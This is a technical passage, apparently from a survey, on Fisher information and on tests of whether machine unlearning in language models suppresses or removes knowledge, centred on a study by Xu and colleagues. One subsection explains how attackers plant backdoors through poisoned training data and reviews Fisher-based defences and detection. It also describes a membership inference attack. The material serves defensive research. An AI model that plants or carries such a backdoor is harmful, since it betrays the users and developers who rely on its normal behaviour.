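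CKA is enough for a first survey that ranks layers or saved copies of one model by how much they changed, or finds layers to examine more closely. It works best when the changes are large compared with those from harmless fine-tuning, the probe set stays the same, and neither a few inputs nor a single component dominates the score. The score can be high even if the model has been altered or has lost a small piece of knowledge. It can also be low when the information is still present, so showing that information is gone requires a probe, a regression or a relearning test.

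## Fisher information: how sensitive the output is to each weight

Fisher information concerns weights and outputs, whereas PCA similarity, PCA shift and CKA concern activations. It describes a single model on a given set of inputs, so to compare a network before and after a weight change, we compute it for each model and compare the two sets of values.

### Definition

For an input x, a model gives each possible label or next token y a probability p(y|x). The score of weight i is the derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to that weight, and its Fisher information is the average squared score:

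Fᵢ = average over inputs x of Σ p(y|x) × (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)², where the sum runs over all y.

The sum weights each label by the model's own probability for it, so the calculation doesn't need correct answers.

The simplest example is a logistic model with one weight w, an input of 1 and two labels, 0 and 1. The probability of label 1 is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The score is 1 - p for label 1 and -p for label 0, so

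F = p(1 - p)² + (1 - p)p² = p(1 - p).

At w = 0, p is 0.5 and F is 0.25. At w = -4, p is 0.018 and F falls to about 0.018, because a slight change in the weight barely changes p when p is so close to 0.

### The link to KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the output of the original model and q is the output after w changes by a small amount δ, then

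KL = Σ p(y) × [log p(y) - log q(y)].

Fisher information appears when we expand log q(y) in powers of δ:

- The terms in δ add up to -δ Σ p × (∂ log p/∂w). Each product p × (∂ log p/∂w) equals ∂p/∂w. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, their derivatives add up to 0. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) sets out this step for whole responses from a language model.
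- The terms in δ² add up to -½δ² Σ p × (∂² log p/∂w²). The second derivative of log p is (∂²p/∂w²)/p - (∂ log p/∂w)². Its first part also disappears in the sum, which leaves ½δ² times the average squared score.

The result is KL ≈ ½Fδ². In the logistic example, raising w from 0 to 0.1 gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125, which matches the exact value to three digits. The approximation fails for large changes, so Fisher values from the original model can't predict the effect of a large update. For example, when w moves from -4 to 0, the formula gives 0.14, but the true divergence is 0.60.

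With many weights, δ is a vector and F is a matrix whose entry for weights i and j is the average product of their scores. The formula becomes KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) states that the error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the update's size.

### Why only the diagonal

The full Fisher information matrix for a model with 6 billion weights has 36 quintillion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one value per weight. This loses all information about how weights act together.

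Suppose the logistic model has two weights and p depends on their sum, which is 0. Every entry of the 2-by-2 Fisher matrix is then 0.25. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.005, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount gives 0. The diagonal alone gives an estimate of 0.0025 in both cases. Large networks have many weights that can compensate for each other, so a high diagonal value doesn't mean a weight is irreplaceable.

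### The procedure

1. Choose a probe set, and process the forget set, the retain set and unrelated data separately.
2. For each example, draw a label from the model's output probabilities and compute the gradient of its log-probability.
3. Square every entry of the gradient.
4. Average the squares over the examples.
5. Repeat this for the changed model on the same inputs, and plot a histogram of the values for each model on a logarithmic scale.

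The running totals need one number per weight, which takes 24 gigabytes for 6 billion weights in 32-bit format. A logarithmic scale can't show zeros, so the number of zeros needs reporting separately. Zeros occur, for example, when a word in the vocabulary never appears in the probe set.

A histogram of the Fisher values, often called the Fisher spectrum, also doesn't show which weight has which value. If an update swaps the Fisher values of two weights, one at 0.01 and the other at 1, the histogram stays the same. Correlating the logarithms of each weight's Fisher values before and after the change reveals such swaps.

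### Squaring must come before averaging

If a weight's gradient is 1 for one example and -1 for another, the average of the squared gradients is 1, but the square of the average gradient is 0. Many programs nevertheless square the average gradient of a batch. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found this in two popular libraries and suspects that it began as a shortcut, because standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used neural network toolkit, return only the combined gradient of a batch.

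If the gradients for one weight are independent, with mean μ and variance s², the expected average of their squares is μ² + s², while the expected square of their average over b examples is μ² + s²/b. At a minimum of the loss μ is zero, so with batches of 128 the square of the average is 128 times smaller than the average square, which is the correct value. An update that made all the gradients equal without changing their size would raise the square of the average 128-fold. The histogram would then move right by about two orders of magnitude, even though the correct values had not changed.

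*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the most extreme form of this shortcut, squaring the gradient of the loss on the entire dataset. At a minimum of that loss the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero for every weight, however sensitive the outputs are to it.

The same problem arises within a single text for language models. If each of 200 tokens gives a weight a gradient of 0.01, squaring each gradient and then summing gives 0.02, but summing the gradients and then squaring gives 4. When the tokens are sampled from the model, the two methods agree on average, because the gradient at each position averages zero given the preceding text. When the tokens are the text's actual ones, the results can differ widely, so anyone publishing a value should state whether one example is a token or a text.

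### True and empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher uses the data's labels in step 2 instead of labels drawn from the model. In the logistic example with label 1, it equals (1 - p)² instead of p(1 - p).

| Weight | Probability of label 1 | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| -4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.96 |

The empirical Fisher mostly measures how wrong the model is about the labels. Its value matches the true Fisher when the model is undecided, but is 55 times as large when the model is confidently wrong and 1/55 as large when it is confidently right.

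Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of the true one, because its labels come from the wrong distribution. They argue that, contrary to the usual defence, a good fit to the data does not ensure that the two converge. The model must also be able to reproduce the true distribution of labels and have enough data to find it. A large network can fit every training label almost perfectly, which sends the empirical Fisher towards zero while the loss is still curved. The paper also gives simple classification problems in which the empirical Fisher is badly wrong even at the minimum, although the classifier is at least 85% accurate.

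Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for a calculation that takes real inputs and averages over the possible labels, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Machine-learning researchers simply call this the Fisher.

Drawing one label per input from the model takes the same computation as using the data's labels, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the true value. But the estimate can be very noisy when the model is nearly certain. At w = -4, 98% of draws give 0.0003 and the other 2% give 0.96. With 100 draws, there is a one in six chance that label 1 never comes up, which makes the estimate 55 times too low. Drawing several labels per input reduces the noise.

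### Rescaling the weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u, applies the ReLU function and multiplies the result by v. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the derivative of the output with respect to u shrinks tenfold, because v is smaller, and the derivative with respect to v grows tenfold.

If u, v and the input are all 1 and the result is the score of a logistic model, both weights have a Fisher value of 0.197 before the rescaling. Afterwards, u has 0.00197 and v has 19.7. If the first layer has many more weights than the second, most of the histogram moves left by two orders of magnitude, even though the network computes the same function. Llama-type models don't use ReLU, but their gated feed-forward layers allow a similar rescaling between two of their weight tables.

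Multiplying each Fisher value by the square of its weight removes this effect. The product is 0.197 for both weights before and after the rescaling, because 10² × 0.00197 and 0.1² × 19.7 are both 0.197. This product measures how sensitive the output is to a given percentage change in the weight.

This correction doesn't help with rotations. In the four-input example, if a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the two last-layer weights for label 1 have Fisher values of 0.19 and 0.08. Rotating the activations and the last layer's weights by 45 degrees leaves the outputs unchanged but makes both values 0.14. The full Fisher matrix avoids this problem when we use it to measure the length of a small change in the model. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) states that this length is the same however we parameterise the weights.

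### Does a leftward shift mean a flatter loss landscape?

Xu and colleagues use the empirical Fisher. They interpret a large leftward shift of the histogram after unlearning as a sign of a flatter loss landscape, one where the loss has smaller second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the logistic example, the second derivative of the loss is exactly p(1 - p), which is the true Fisher.

The empirical Fisher can rise when the second derivative falls. If unlearning lowers w from 0 to -4, the second derivative falls by a factor of 14 while the empirical Fisher nearly quadruples. If w instead falls from 4, where the model gives the label a high probability, to -4, the second derivative is the same before and after, but the empirical Fisher rises 3,000-fold.

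For a deep network, even the true Fisher only approximates the second derivatives. Kunstner and colleagues show that the error depends on how wrong the predictions are and is zero for a perfect fit. Unlearning deliberately makes predictions on the forget set wrong, so the approximation is weaker on the data of interest.

The theoretical argument of Xu and colleagues doesn't establish the direction of the shift either. Their formula for a single weight limits how much its Fisher value can change but allows both increases and decreases. Their formula for the average has a minus sign that doesn't follow from the single-weight formula.

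The histogram can also move left because the output scores have become less sensitive to the weights. Each gradient has two factors, the error at the output scores and the response of those scores to the weight. Confident wrong answers bring the error close to its maximum. If accuracy has collapsed and the empirical Fisher values have still fallen, the response has probably shrunk.

Fisher information can shrink because the weights have grown. Transformers rescale activation vectors by their length, so if the weights that produce a vector grow tenfold, the rescaled vector stays the same and those weights' Fisher values fall 100-fold. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proposes limits on the weights because unlearning with the usual loss can make both weights and gradients grow uncontrollably. Larger gradients would move the histogram right, so it's hard to predict which way it will move overall.

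Collapsed outputs can also produce low values, at least for the true Fisher. If the model predicts the same token with near certainty for every input, small weight changes have almost no effect on its probabilities. The true Fisher values then approach zero because the model has failed, so they don't show whether training has reached a broad minimum.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, helps identify the kind of collapse. After 100 requests to unlearn by gradient ascent, Xu and colleagues report infinite perplexity for Yi-6B, meaning the model assigned some correct tokens a probability of practically zero. Training on random labels at the highest learning rate gave a perplexity of about 64,000 on the forget set. Yi-6B has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, so this is the perplexity of a model that spreads its probability evenly across them. Because an even spread is the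 opposite of saturation, saturation can't explain a leftward shift in that case.

| Possible cause | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits the labels more confidently | Falls | Falls further | The loss on these data is lower |
| The model is nearly certain of wrong answers | Falls | Rises, unless the scores respond much less to the weights | High loss, with almost all the probability on one token |
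| The weights have a different scale | Changes by the same factor as the empirical value | Changes by the same factor as the true value | The outputs are similar, and multiplying by the squared weights removes the shift |
| The outputs have become less sensitive | Falls | Usually falls | Random noise in the weights changes the outputs less, at a similar loss |

The noise test in the last row needs no gradients. An evaluator adds small, independent random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation proportional to the weight's size, and measures the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.1% of each weight, the average divergence is about ½ × 0.001² times the sum of each Fisher value multiplied by the square of its weight. The average rise in the loss under the same noise measures the curvature of the loss. If neither the divergence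 nor the rise in the loss is smaller after unlearning, the leftward shift doesn't show a flatter landscape.

### Protecting weights during further training

Fisher information became popular in continual learning through elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. EWC helps a network to learn a new task without forgetting an old one by adding a penalty to the new task's loss:

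loss = new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ - wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the weight after training on the old task, Fᵢ is its Fisher value on the old data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, the penalty is the diagonal approximation of the KL divergence, so it discourages changes that would alter the old outputs. EWC uses Fisher values from one model to decide which weights to protect and doesn't compare spectra before and after training.

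The original EWC paper didn't explain how to compute the Fisher values, and later programs compute them in different ways. Van de Ven compared five methods on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and ran each method with 30 random seeds.

| Fisher calculation | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.9% | 972 s |
| The same, with only 500 inputs per task | 84.6% | 668 s |
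| One label drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| The data's labels (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| The data's labels, with batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

Van de Ven concludes that the exact calculation is substantially better and that using fewer inputs is a better way to save time than approximating the labels. The evidence for the first claim is modest. The exact version beats the empirical one by 1.6 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.7, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error if the runs are independent. On an easier test with handwritten digits, all five versions reached about 99%. The exact calculation also takes little compute here because each task has only two labels. A language model would need a separate gradient for each token in its vocabulary, so drawing labels is more practical.

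Even a crude Fisher estimate worked well for EWC, partly because van de Ven chose the best λ for each version. For the digits, the best λ was orders of magnitude larger with batches than with the exact calculation. Tuning λ in this way can compensate for an error of scale. A spectrum has no such adjustment, and evaluators look at the scale when they compare histograms.

### Selecting weights to unlearn

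Unlearning methods use the same values to find weights that matter for the forget set. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, combine them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each table of weights W and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product BA it adds to W. Their method chooses the starting values of B and A as follows:

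- Compute the empirical Fisher on the forget set and on the retain set, and divide the first by the second. A high ratio marks a weight that matters for the forget set but not for fluent language in general.
- Add up the ratios in each row of W and multiply the row by the square root of the sum.
- Find the best low-rank approximation of this weighted table, undo the weighting, and use the result as the starting BA.
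- Subtract BA from W, so that the outputs stay the same until unlearning begins.

Rescaling a layer changes both Fisher values by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, the second step gives all the weights in a row the same importance, so the method selects units rather than individual weights.

Cha and colleagues tested the Fisher-based start against LoRA's standard start by removing 32 memorised passages from GPT-Neo language models. With their own unlearning loss, which favours the next most likely token over the unwanted one, the Fisher-based start cut the training needed by the largest model from 17.8 passes over the data to 10.3. Perplexity on general text, which was 10.4 before unlearning, rose to 16.0 instead of 22.2. With a loss based on gradient ascent, the Fisher-based start also halved the training time, but perplexity was 68.7 instead of 61.1. The Fisher-based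 start therefore speeds up the damage a loss causes as well as the unlearning. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of the Fisher weighting from that of starting with parts of the existing weights.

According to *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026), a successor called VILA corrects these Fisher estimates for scores whose average isn't zero. The correction matters because the average squared score equals the variance only when the average score is zero. In the logistic example at w = -4, a dataset in which every label is 1 gives the same score each time, so the variance of the score is 0, but the empirical Fisher is 0.96.

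Other methods use Fisher values to limit damage. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) divides unlearning updates by Fisher values from the retain set, so that the weights most important to that set move least. It computes these values from batch gradients, so it has the problem described above. *FIRM* (2026) is for federated unlearning, in which several parties keep their data private and send only model information to a central server. Each party computes the empirical Fisher on its own data to find which weights are sensitive. Squared gradients have no sign, so *FIRM* gets the direction of the update from separate training runs.

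### Removing and detecting planted behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by altering some of its training data. The model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and then gives the attacker's chosen answer. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, report that image classifiers with backdoors end training in sharper minima than clean ones. They measured sharpness by the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction, which by the end of training was well above a clean model's for each of four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

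The defence fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean data. One added loss term favours smoother minima, and another uses Fisher information to protect the weights that matter for clean inputs. A variant that changes only the singular values of each weight matrix runs almost five times as fast.

The experiments support the link to sharpness better than the theory does. Karim and colleagues prove a higher upper bound on the curvature of the backdoored model's loss, but this doesn't imply that the curvature itself is higher. The comparison also needs a clean model trained in the same way, which someone checking a downloaded model rarely has.

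*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) instead associates established backdoors with low curvature, and hypothesises that poisoned data have unusually low total Fisher information. It also describes a defence for federated training that computes Fisher values for each participant and reduces the influence of those whose pattern of important weights is abnormal. The two accounts may apply to different losses or stages of training, but until someone tests them side by side, neither a leftward nor a rightward shift is a reliable sign of a backdoor.

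A defender who already knows which data are poisoned can remove their influence without settling this question. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) does this for a model that guesses which websites people visit over an anonymous network. It uses Fisher values to estimate how much each weight contributes to given training data, then adjusts the weights to remove the influence of the poisoned examples.

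## Telling suppressed knowledge from lost knowledge in language models

Xu and colleagues used relearning and all the measures described so far to test whether unlearned knowledge was suppressed or lost. Their study first appeared in 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted an extended version in 2026.

### The experiment and its four outcomes

Most of the results come from two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with about 6 and 7 billion weights. Yi-6B had to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B had to unlearn mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues compared six methods from three families:

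- gradient ascent, either alone, with normal training on the retain set, or with a penalty when the outputs on the retain set drift away from the original model's;
- negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises the model for agreeing with the forget set, either alone or with the same retain-set penalty;
- training on random labels.

Each model received either one unlearning request or a series of 6 to 100, with each request in a series applied to the model produced by the previous one. Relearning then used either the whole forget set or up to the same amount of retain-set or unrelated text.

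Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. It is reversible if relearning restores performance to roughly its original level, and irreversible if performance stays near its unlearned level. It is catastrophic if overall performance collapses, and non-catastrophic if the damage is modest or limited to the forget set. The table gives an example of each combination, with Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy in the original, unlearned and restored models.

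| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Non-catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent: 78.9%, 60.3%, 76.9% | 50 requests, a selective method: 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% |
| Catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, low learning rate: 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 100 requests, gradient ascent, high learning rate: 78.9%, 0.05%, 2.1% |

The goal of unlearning is the top right cell, though Xu and colleagues call their example in that cell only "seemingly" irreversible. The definitions have no numerical cutoffs, so some runs fit neither column. For example, after 100 NPO requests at the high learning rate, accuracy fell to 37.8%, and relearning raised it to 57.0%, about halfway back to its original level.

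### Two collapses that look alike

The central comparison is between the two catastrophic cases. They use the same model, method and number of requests, and differ only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Yi-6B, 100 requests, gradient ascent | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | 9.1% | 0.05% |
| Forget-set accuracy, restored | 80.0% | 2.1% |
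| Retain-set accuracy, restored (originally 65.5%) | 65.0% | 1.8% |
| Mean PCA distance on the forget set, unlearned | 11.5 | 133 |
| Mean PCA distance on the forget set, restored | 1.4 | 105 |
| CKA with the original | Fairly stable, and recovers with relearning | Close to 0 in most layers, and stays there |
| Empirical Fisher spectrum | Shifts left, then largely returns | Shifts left by orders of magnitude in middle and deep layers, and stays there |

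Both unlearned models have lost nearly all their accuracy, so testing them before relearning would not distinguish them. The internal measures differ clearly. Relearning brings the average activations close to where they started at the lower rate, but reverses only about a fifth of their movement at the higher rate.

After a single request, the internal changes were much smaller. PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1, and the Fisher spectrum shifted only slightly and then returned. Gradient ascent lowered CKA the most, while NPO kept it much higher.

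The number of requests also mattered for Qwen-2.5-7B. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, six gradient-ascent requests cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, from 80.1% to zero, and relearning restored it to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same rate, relearning restored nothing. Yi-6B did recover from 100 requests at this rate, but the two models differed in design and in the data they unlearned, so the comparison can't show whether mathematics is easier to destroy than other knowledge.

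The study also tested a membership inference attack, which uses a model's output probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. This version scores a text by the average log-probability of its least likely tokens. The reported percentage is how often a forget-set text outscores a retain-set text, where 50% means no separation. Yi-6B scored 70.8% originally and 26.1% after unlearning at the high rate. After relearning it scored 74.5%, above the original, although it could predict only 2.1% of the forget set's tokens. Xu and colleagues explain that the attack measures a gap in probability between two sets of text, which can reappear in a model that no longer works.

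### What recovery proves

At the lower learning rate, the best evidence that knowledge survived comes from tests unrelated to the relearning data. Yi-6B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.6% to zero after unlearning, then returned to 39.9% after relearning on abstracts and code. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, fell from 73.1% to 19.6%, about chance level, then rose to 70.2%. Brief training on abstracts and code could hardly have taught these skills from scratch, so unlearning must have suppressed them.

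The evidence about the forget set is weaker, because relearning used the same text as the test. A model that had lost the text completely might also do well after such training. Restored models often beat the original on the forget set, by as much as 4.9 percentage points, while their retain-set accuracy hardly rose. Extra training on the test text may explain this more simply than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning followed by relearning reinforces useful features. Giving the original model the same extra training would show which explanation is right.

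Relearning on other text avoids this problem. As reported earlier, it brought one collapsed model back to 76% with retain-set text and 66% with unrelated text. But these figures count individual tokens, and a competent language model can predict many tokens in an abstract it has never seen. Some of the recovery is therefore probably general fluency.

To separate surviving knowledge from new learning, an evaluator needs a control model that was never trained on the data. *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses this design for speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad. It reports that models whose first language was German later relearned it in fewer steps than control models whose first language was English needed to learn it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, so these layers probably held most of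 the surviving knowledge.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, apply a similar control to unlearned language models. They train each model further on questions about some of the forgotten people, test it on the others, and subtract the recovery rate of a retain-only model given the same training. Xu and colleagues have no such control. They also have no model retrained without the forgotten data, so they can't test whether the unlearned model is approximately indistinguishable from one. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", treats this as the defining test of unlearning.

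A failure to recover is just as hard to interpret. The restored model at the high learning rate had a perplexity of about 137,000 on the forget set and 758,000 on the retain set, compared with 3.8 and 7.8 originally. It also scored zero on GSM8K. The damage is too general to tell whether the model lost the forget set's content in particular.

Relearning may have done some of the damage. The paper lists one learning rate for each pair of unlearning and relearning runs, which suggests that both used it. In one run with six requests at the high rate, gradient ascent combined with retain-set training left Yi-6B with 77.0% accuracy on the forget set and 37.8% on GSM8K. After relearning on the forget set, they fell to 61.6% and 7.3%. Training that harms a model that still works fairly well is a poor test of whether a collapsed one can recover. Relearning at 5 × 10⁻⁶ after unlearning at 3 × 10⁻⁵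 would be a better test.

### Does distance predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues argue that mean PCA distance before relearning predicts whether a model will recover. Their results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B support this. Models with distances of 9.6, 11.5 and 133 had accuracies of 80.8%, 80.0% and 2.1% after relearning. The 95% confidence intervals for the two larger distances, 2 to 21 and 60 to 206, don't overlap.

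Distance is most useful when accuracy has already fallen to about zero, because accuracy can then no longer separate suppressed knowledge from lost knowledge. In another run, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B had 0.00% accuracy and a distance of 31.7, and relearning on the forget set restored 79.2%. The run with a distance of 133 had 0.05% accuracy, and relearning restored almost nothing.

The same measure fails when one threshold has to cover several models. For each model and method, the table shows the largest distance at which relearning restored forget-set accuracy to more than 70% and the smallest distance at which it didn't. All runs involve 100 requests and relearning on the forget set. The percentages are forget-set accuracy before and after relearning.

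| Model and method | Largest distance with recovery | Smallest distance without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 31.7 (0.0% to 79.2%) | 133 (0.05% to 2.1%) |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 40.4 (48.4% to 77.0%) | 77.5 (2.3% to 4.5%) |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 18.5 (75.3% to 78.6%) | 49.5 (30.1% to 45.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 2.56 (0.0% to 77.2%) | 33.9 (0.0% to 0.2%) |
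| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 0.49 (70.3% to 80.1%) | 1.26 (20.6% to 43.6%) |

Within each row, the more distant model recovers less. But no single threshold works for gradient ascent on both models, because it would have to lie above 40.4 for Qwen3-14B and below 33.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Differences in activation scale may explain this, but not why a threshold also fails across methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which recovered from a distance of 2.56 after gradient ascent but only partly from 1.26 after NPO. NPO may have caused changes outside the plane of the first two principal components, which this measure can't detect. On Qwen3-14B, by contrast, any threshold between 40.4 and 49.5 would correctly classify all the runs with both methods.

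Even a threshold for one model and one method may not carry over to other data, because relearning can reduce similar distances by very different amounts. When Yi-6B unlearned TOFU's invented facts by gradient ascent at the high learning rate, its distance was 12.0, and relearning reduced it only to 11.0. On abstracts and code, relearning reduced the distance from 11.5 to 1.4. The paper gives no accuracies for the TOFU runs, so it isn't clear how much knowledge returned.

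Xu and colleagues also tested four other unlearning methods, each at three learning rates: RMU, which pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random target; UnDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own outputs; AltPO, which rewards alternative answers; and PDU, which treats preserving other abilities as a constraint. Across these twelve runs, larger distances went with poorer recovery, with a rank correlation of -0.92 between distance and restored accuracy. However, forget-set accuracy before relearning had not yet fallen to zero, so it predicted restored accuracy equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and distance added nothing to the prediction.

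The learning rate is another competing predictor of recovery. In the gradient-ascent runs on abstracts and code with 100 requests, every model recovered at rates of 6 × 10⁻⁶ or below and none did at 3 × 10⁻⁵ or above. A high rate increases the distance and may also make relearning harmful, so part of the link between distance and recovery could come from the choice of rate. A developer who knows the rate may learn little more from the distance, but it could be more useful to an outside evaluator, who usually doesn't know the rate.

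Recovery also depends on the relearning data. The Yi-6B model at a distance of 31.7 was retrained on text amounting to 60% of the forget set's size. Its accuracy returned to 77% with forget-set text, 45% with retain-set text and 39% with unrelated text. The distance after relearning was smaller when accuracy was higher, at 4.3, 14.7 and 17.5 respectively. Distance can therefore track a recovery as it happens, but a single distance measured before relearning can't predict all three outcomes.

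Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed relearning budget and data source, and acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to define. Setting a usable threshold would require several runs with the same model, method, data and relearning procedure, including some known to recover the knowledge and some known not to. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, these runs don't show whether a value between 32 and 133 means the knowledge is suppressed or lost. Calibration is worthwhile mainly for someone with many saved copies to screen, because for a single model it takes more work than the relearning test it would replace.

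Readers can't run the same check on CKA or Fisher information, because the paper reports both only as plots. Two of its tables also disagree in places. For gradient ascent with the retain-set penalty at the lowest learning rate, one gives a forget-set accuracy of 3.8% after unlearning and the other 35.4%. Their accuracies for plain gradient ascent agree to within 0.1 percentage points.

### A targeted case that did not recover

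In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never found forgetting that was both irreversible and limited to the forget set. They then restricted the relearning data and used the selective method mentioned earlier, which combines gradient ascent, retain-set training and a technique called WAGLE.

| Model and relearning data | Forget-set accuracy: original, unlearned, restored | Retain-set accuracy: original, unlearned, restored |
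|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, half of the retain set | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |
| Yi-6B, unrelated text | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, unrelated text | 78.3%, 48.5%, 53.2% | 63.0%, 56.5%, 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, unrelated text | 76.4%, 42.6%, 49.8% | 63.5%, 53.5%, 56.2% |

In all four runs, accuracy fell far more on the forget set than on the retain set, and relearning restored less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. However, accuracy on the retain set still fell by up to 14 percentage points, which is considerable damage.

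None of these tests used the forget set for relearning, although it was by far the most effective source in the earlier comparison. In that comparison, the collapsed Yi-6B model reached only 45% after relearning on a somewhat larger share of retain-set text, but 67% after relearning on a tenth of the forget set. With retain-set text alone, its collapse would have looked largely irreversible too. The 46.9% in the first row is therefore compatible with suppression.

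The distances also don't show whether the knowledge was suppressed or lost. In the first row, the forget-set distance was 11.8 after unlearning and 9.0 after relearning. Xu and colleagues call the forget-set distances in the Yi-6B runs large and unrecoverable, but after gradient ascent on the same model, relearning on the forget set almost eliminated a distance of 11.5.

Topic alone may also be a poor guide to how much forgotten information a relearning text will restore. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended on how closely the syntax of the relearning text matched that of the forgotten text. After about 24 training steps, text with similar syntax had almost fully restored the forgotten information, while text that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect. A test that uses only one unrelated text could therefore underestimate how much another would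 restore if its syntax were closer to that of the forgotten text. An evaluator who wants to claim that the forgetting is irreversible should include the forget set itself in the relearning data and use a control model that had not been trained on it before.

### How far the theory goes

To explain why some forgetting is reversible, Xu and colleagues treat unlearning as a small change to the weights of every layer. The change in the output is then a sum of terms, some involving the update to one layer, some the updates to two layers, and so on. They argue that when updates are small or localised, mainly single-layer terms remain and the representations can be recovered, while large updates across many layers accumulate into lasting damage.

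Larger updates can make the combined terms dominate the single-layer terms. As a rough calculation, suppose a network has 32 layers, each update changes its layer's output by 0.1%, and later layers pass changes on without amplifying them. The 32 single-layer terms then add up to at most 3.2% of the output, and the 496 two-layer terms to at most 0.05%. If each update changes its layer's output by 10%, the limits are 320% and 496%.

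This explains how a higher learning rate could cause disproportionate damage, but not why the damage would be irreversible, because the expansion describes only how far the output moves. In the four-input example, reversing the signs of the last layer's weights is a very large update but easy to repair, while change C is smaller and no later layer can undo it. A theory of reversibility would need to show which changes brief training on given data can undo.

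*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, also from ICML 2026, gives some independent support to the part of the argument about later layers. It extends TOFU to five languages and finds that unlearning acts mainly in later layers, leaving the early layers' shared representation of different languages largely intact. A single adjustment to the activations, with no further training, recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

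That result conflicts with Xu and colleagues' broader conclusion that only explicit relearning can reverse this kind of forgetting. They made four attempts to recover a collapsed Yi-6B without further training, and each left its accuracy at 0.03% or less. These attempts may have failed because the model had collapsed completely, but their failure doesn't show that relearning is necessary.

Xu and colleagues also state that their protocol offers no formal privacy guarantee and that much larger models and production systems remain untested. The largest model in the study has 14 billion weights.

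### Other predictors of recovery

Researchers have also tested whether the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicts resistance to relearning. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method for removing toxic language moves the weights further than two alternatives and resists relearning better. It notes that this agrees with a 2025 study by Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that unlearning methods that moved the weights further were more resistant to relearning.

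In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that which weights move matters more than how far they move. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost the same distance, 0.75 and 0.77. After relearning, a score for how much of the forgotten text the model reproduces rose by 0.12 for NPO and 0.42 for RMU.

Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), takes three steps:

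1. Rate each weight's importance for the forget set as its size times the typical activation of its input on the forget set, divided by that on the retain set. Swap the two activations to get its importance for the retain set.
2. Square the update to each weight, and take the cosine between these squares and each list of importance ratings.
3. Subtract the retain-set cosine from the forget-set cosine.

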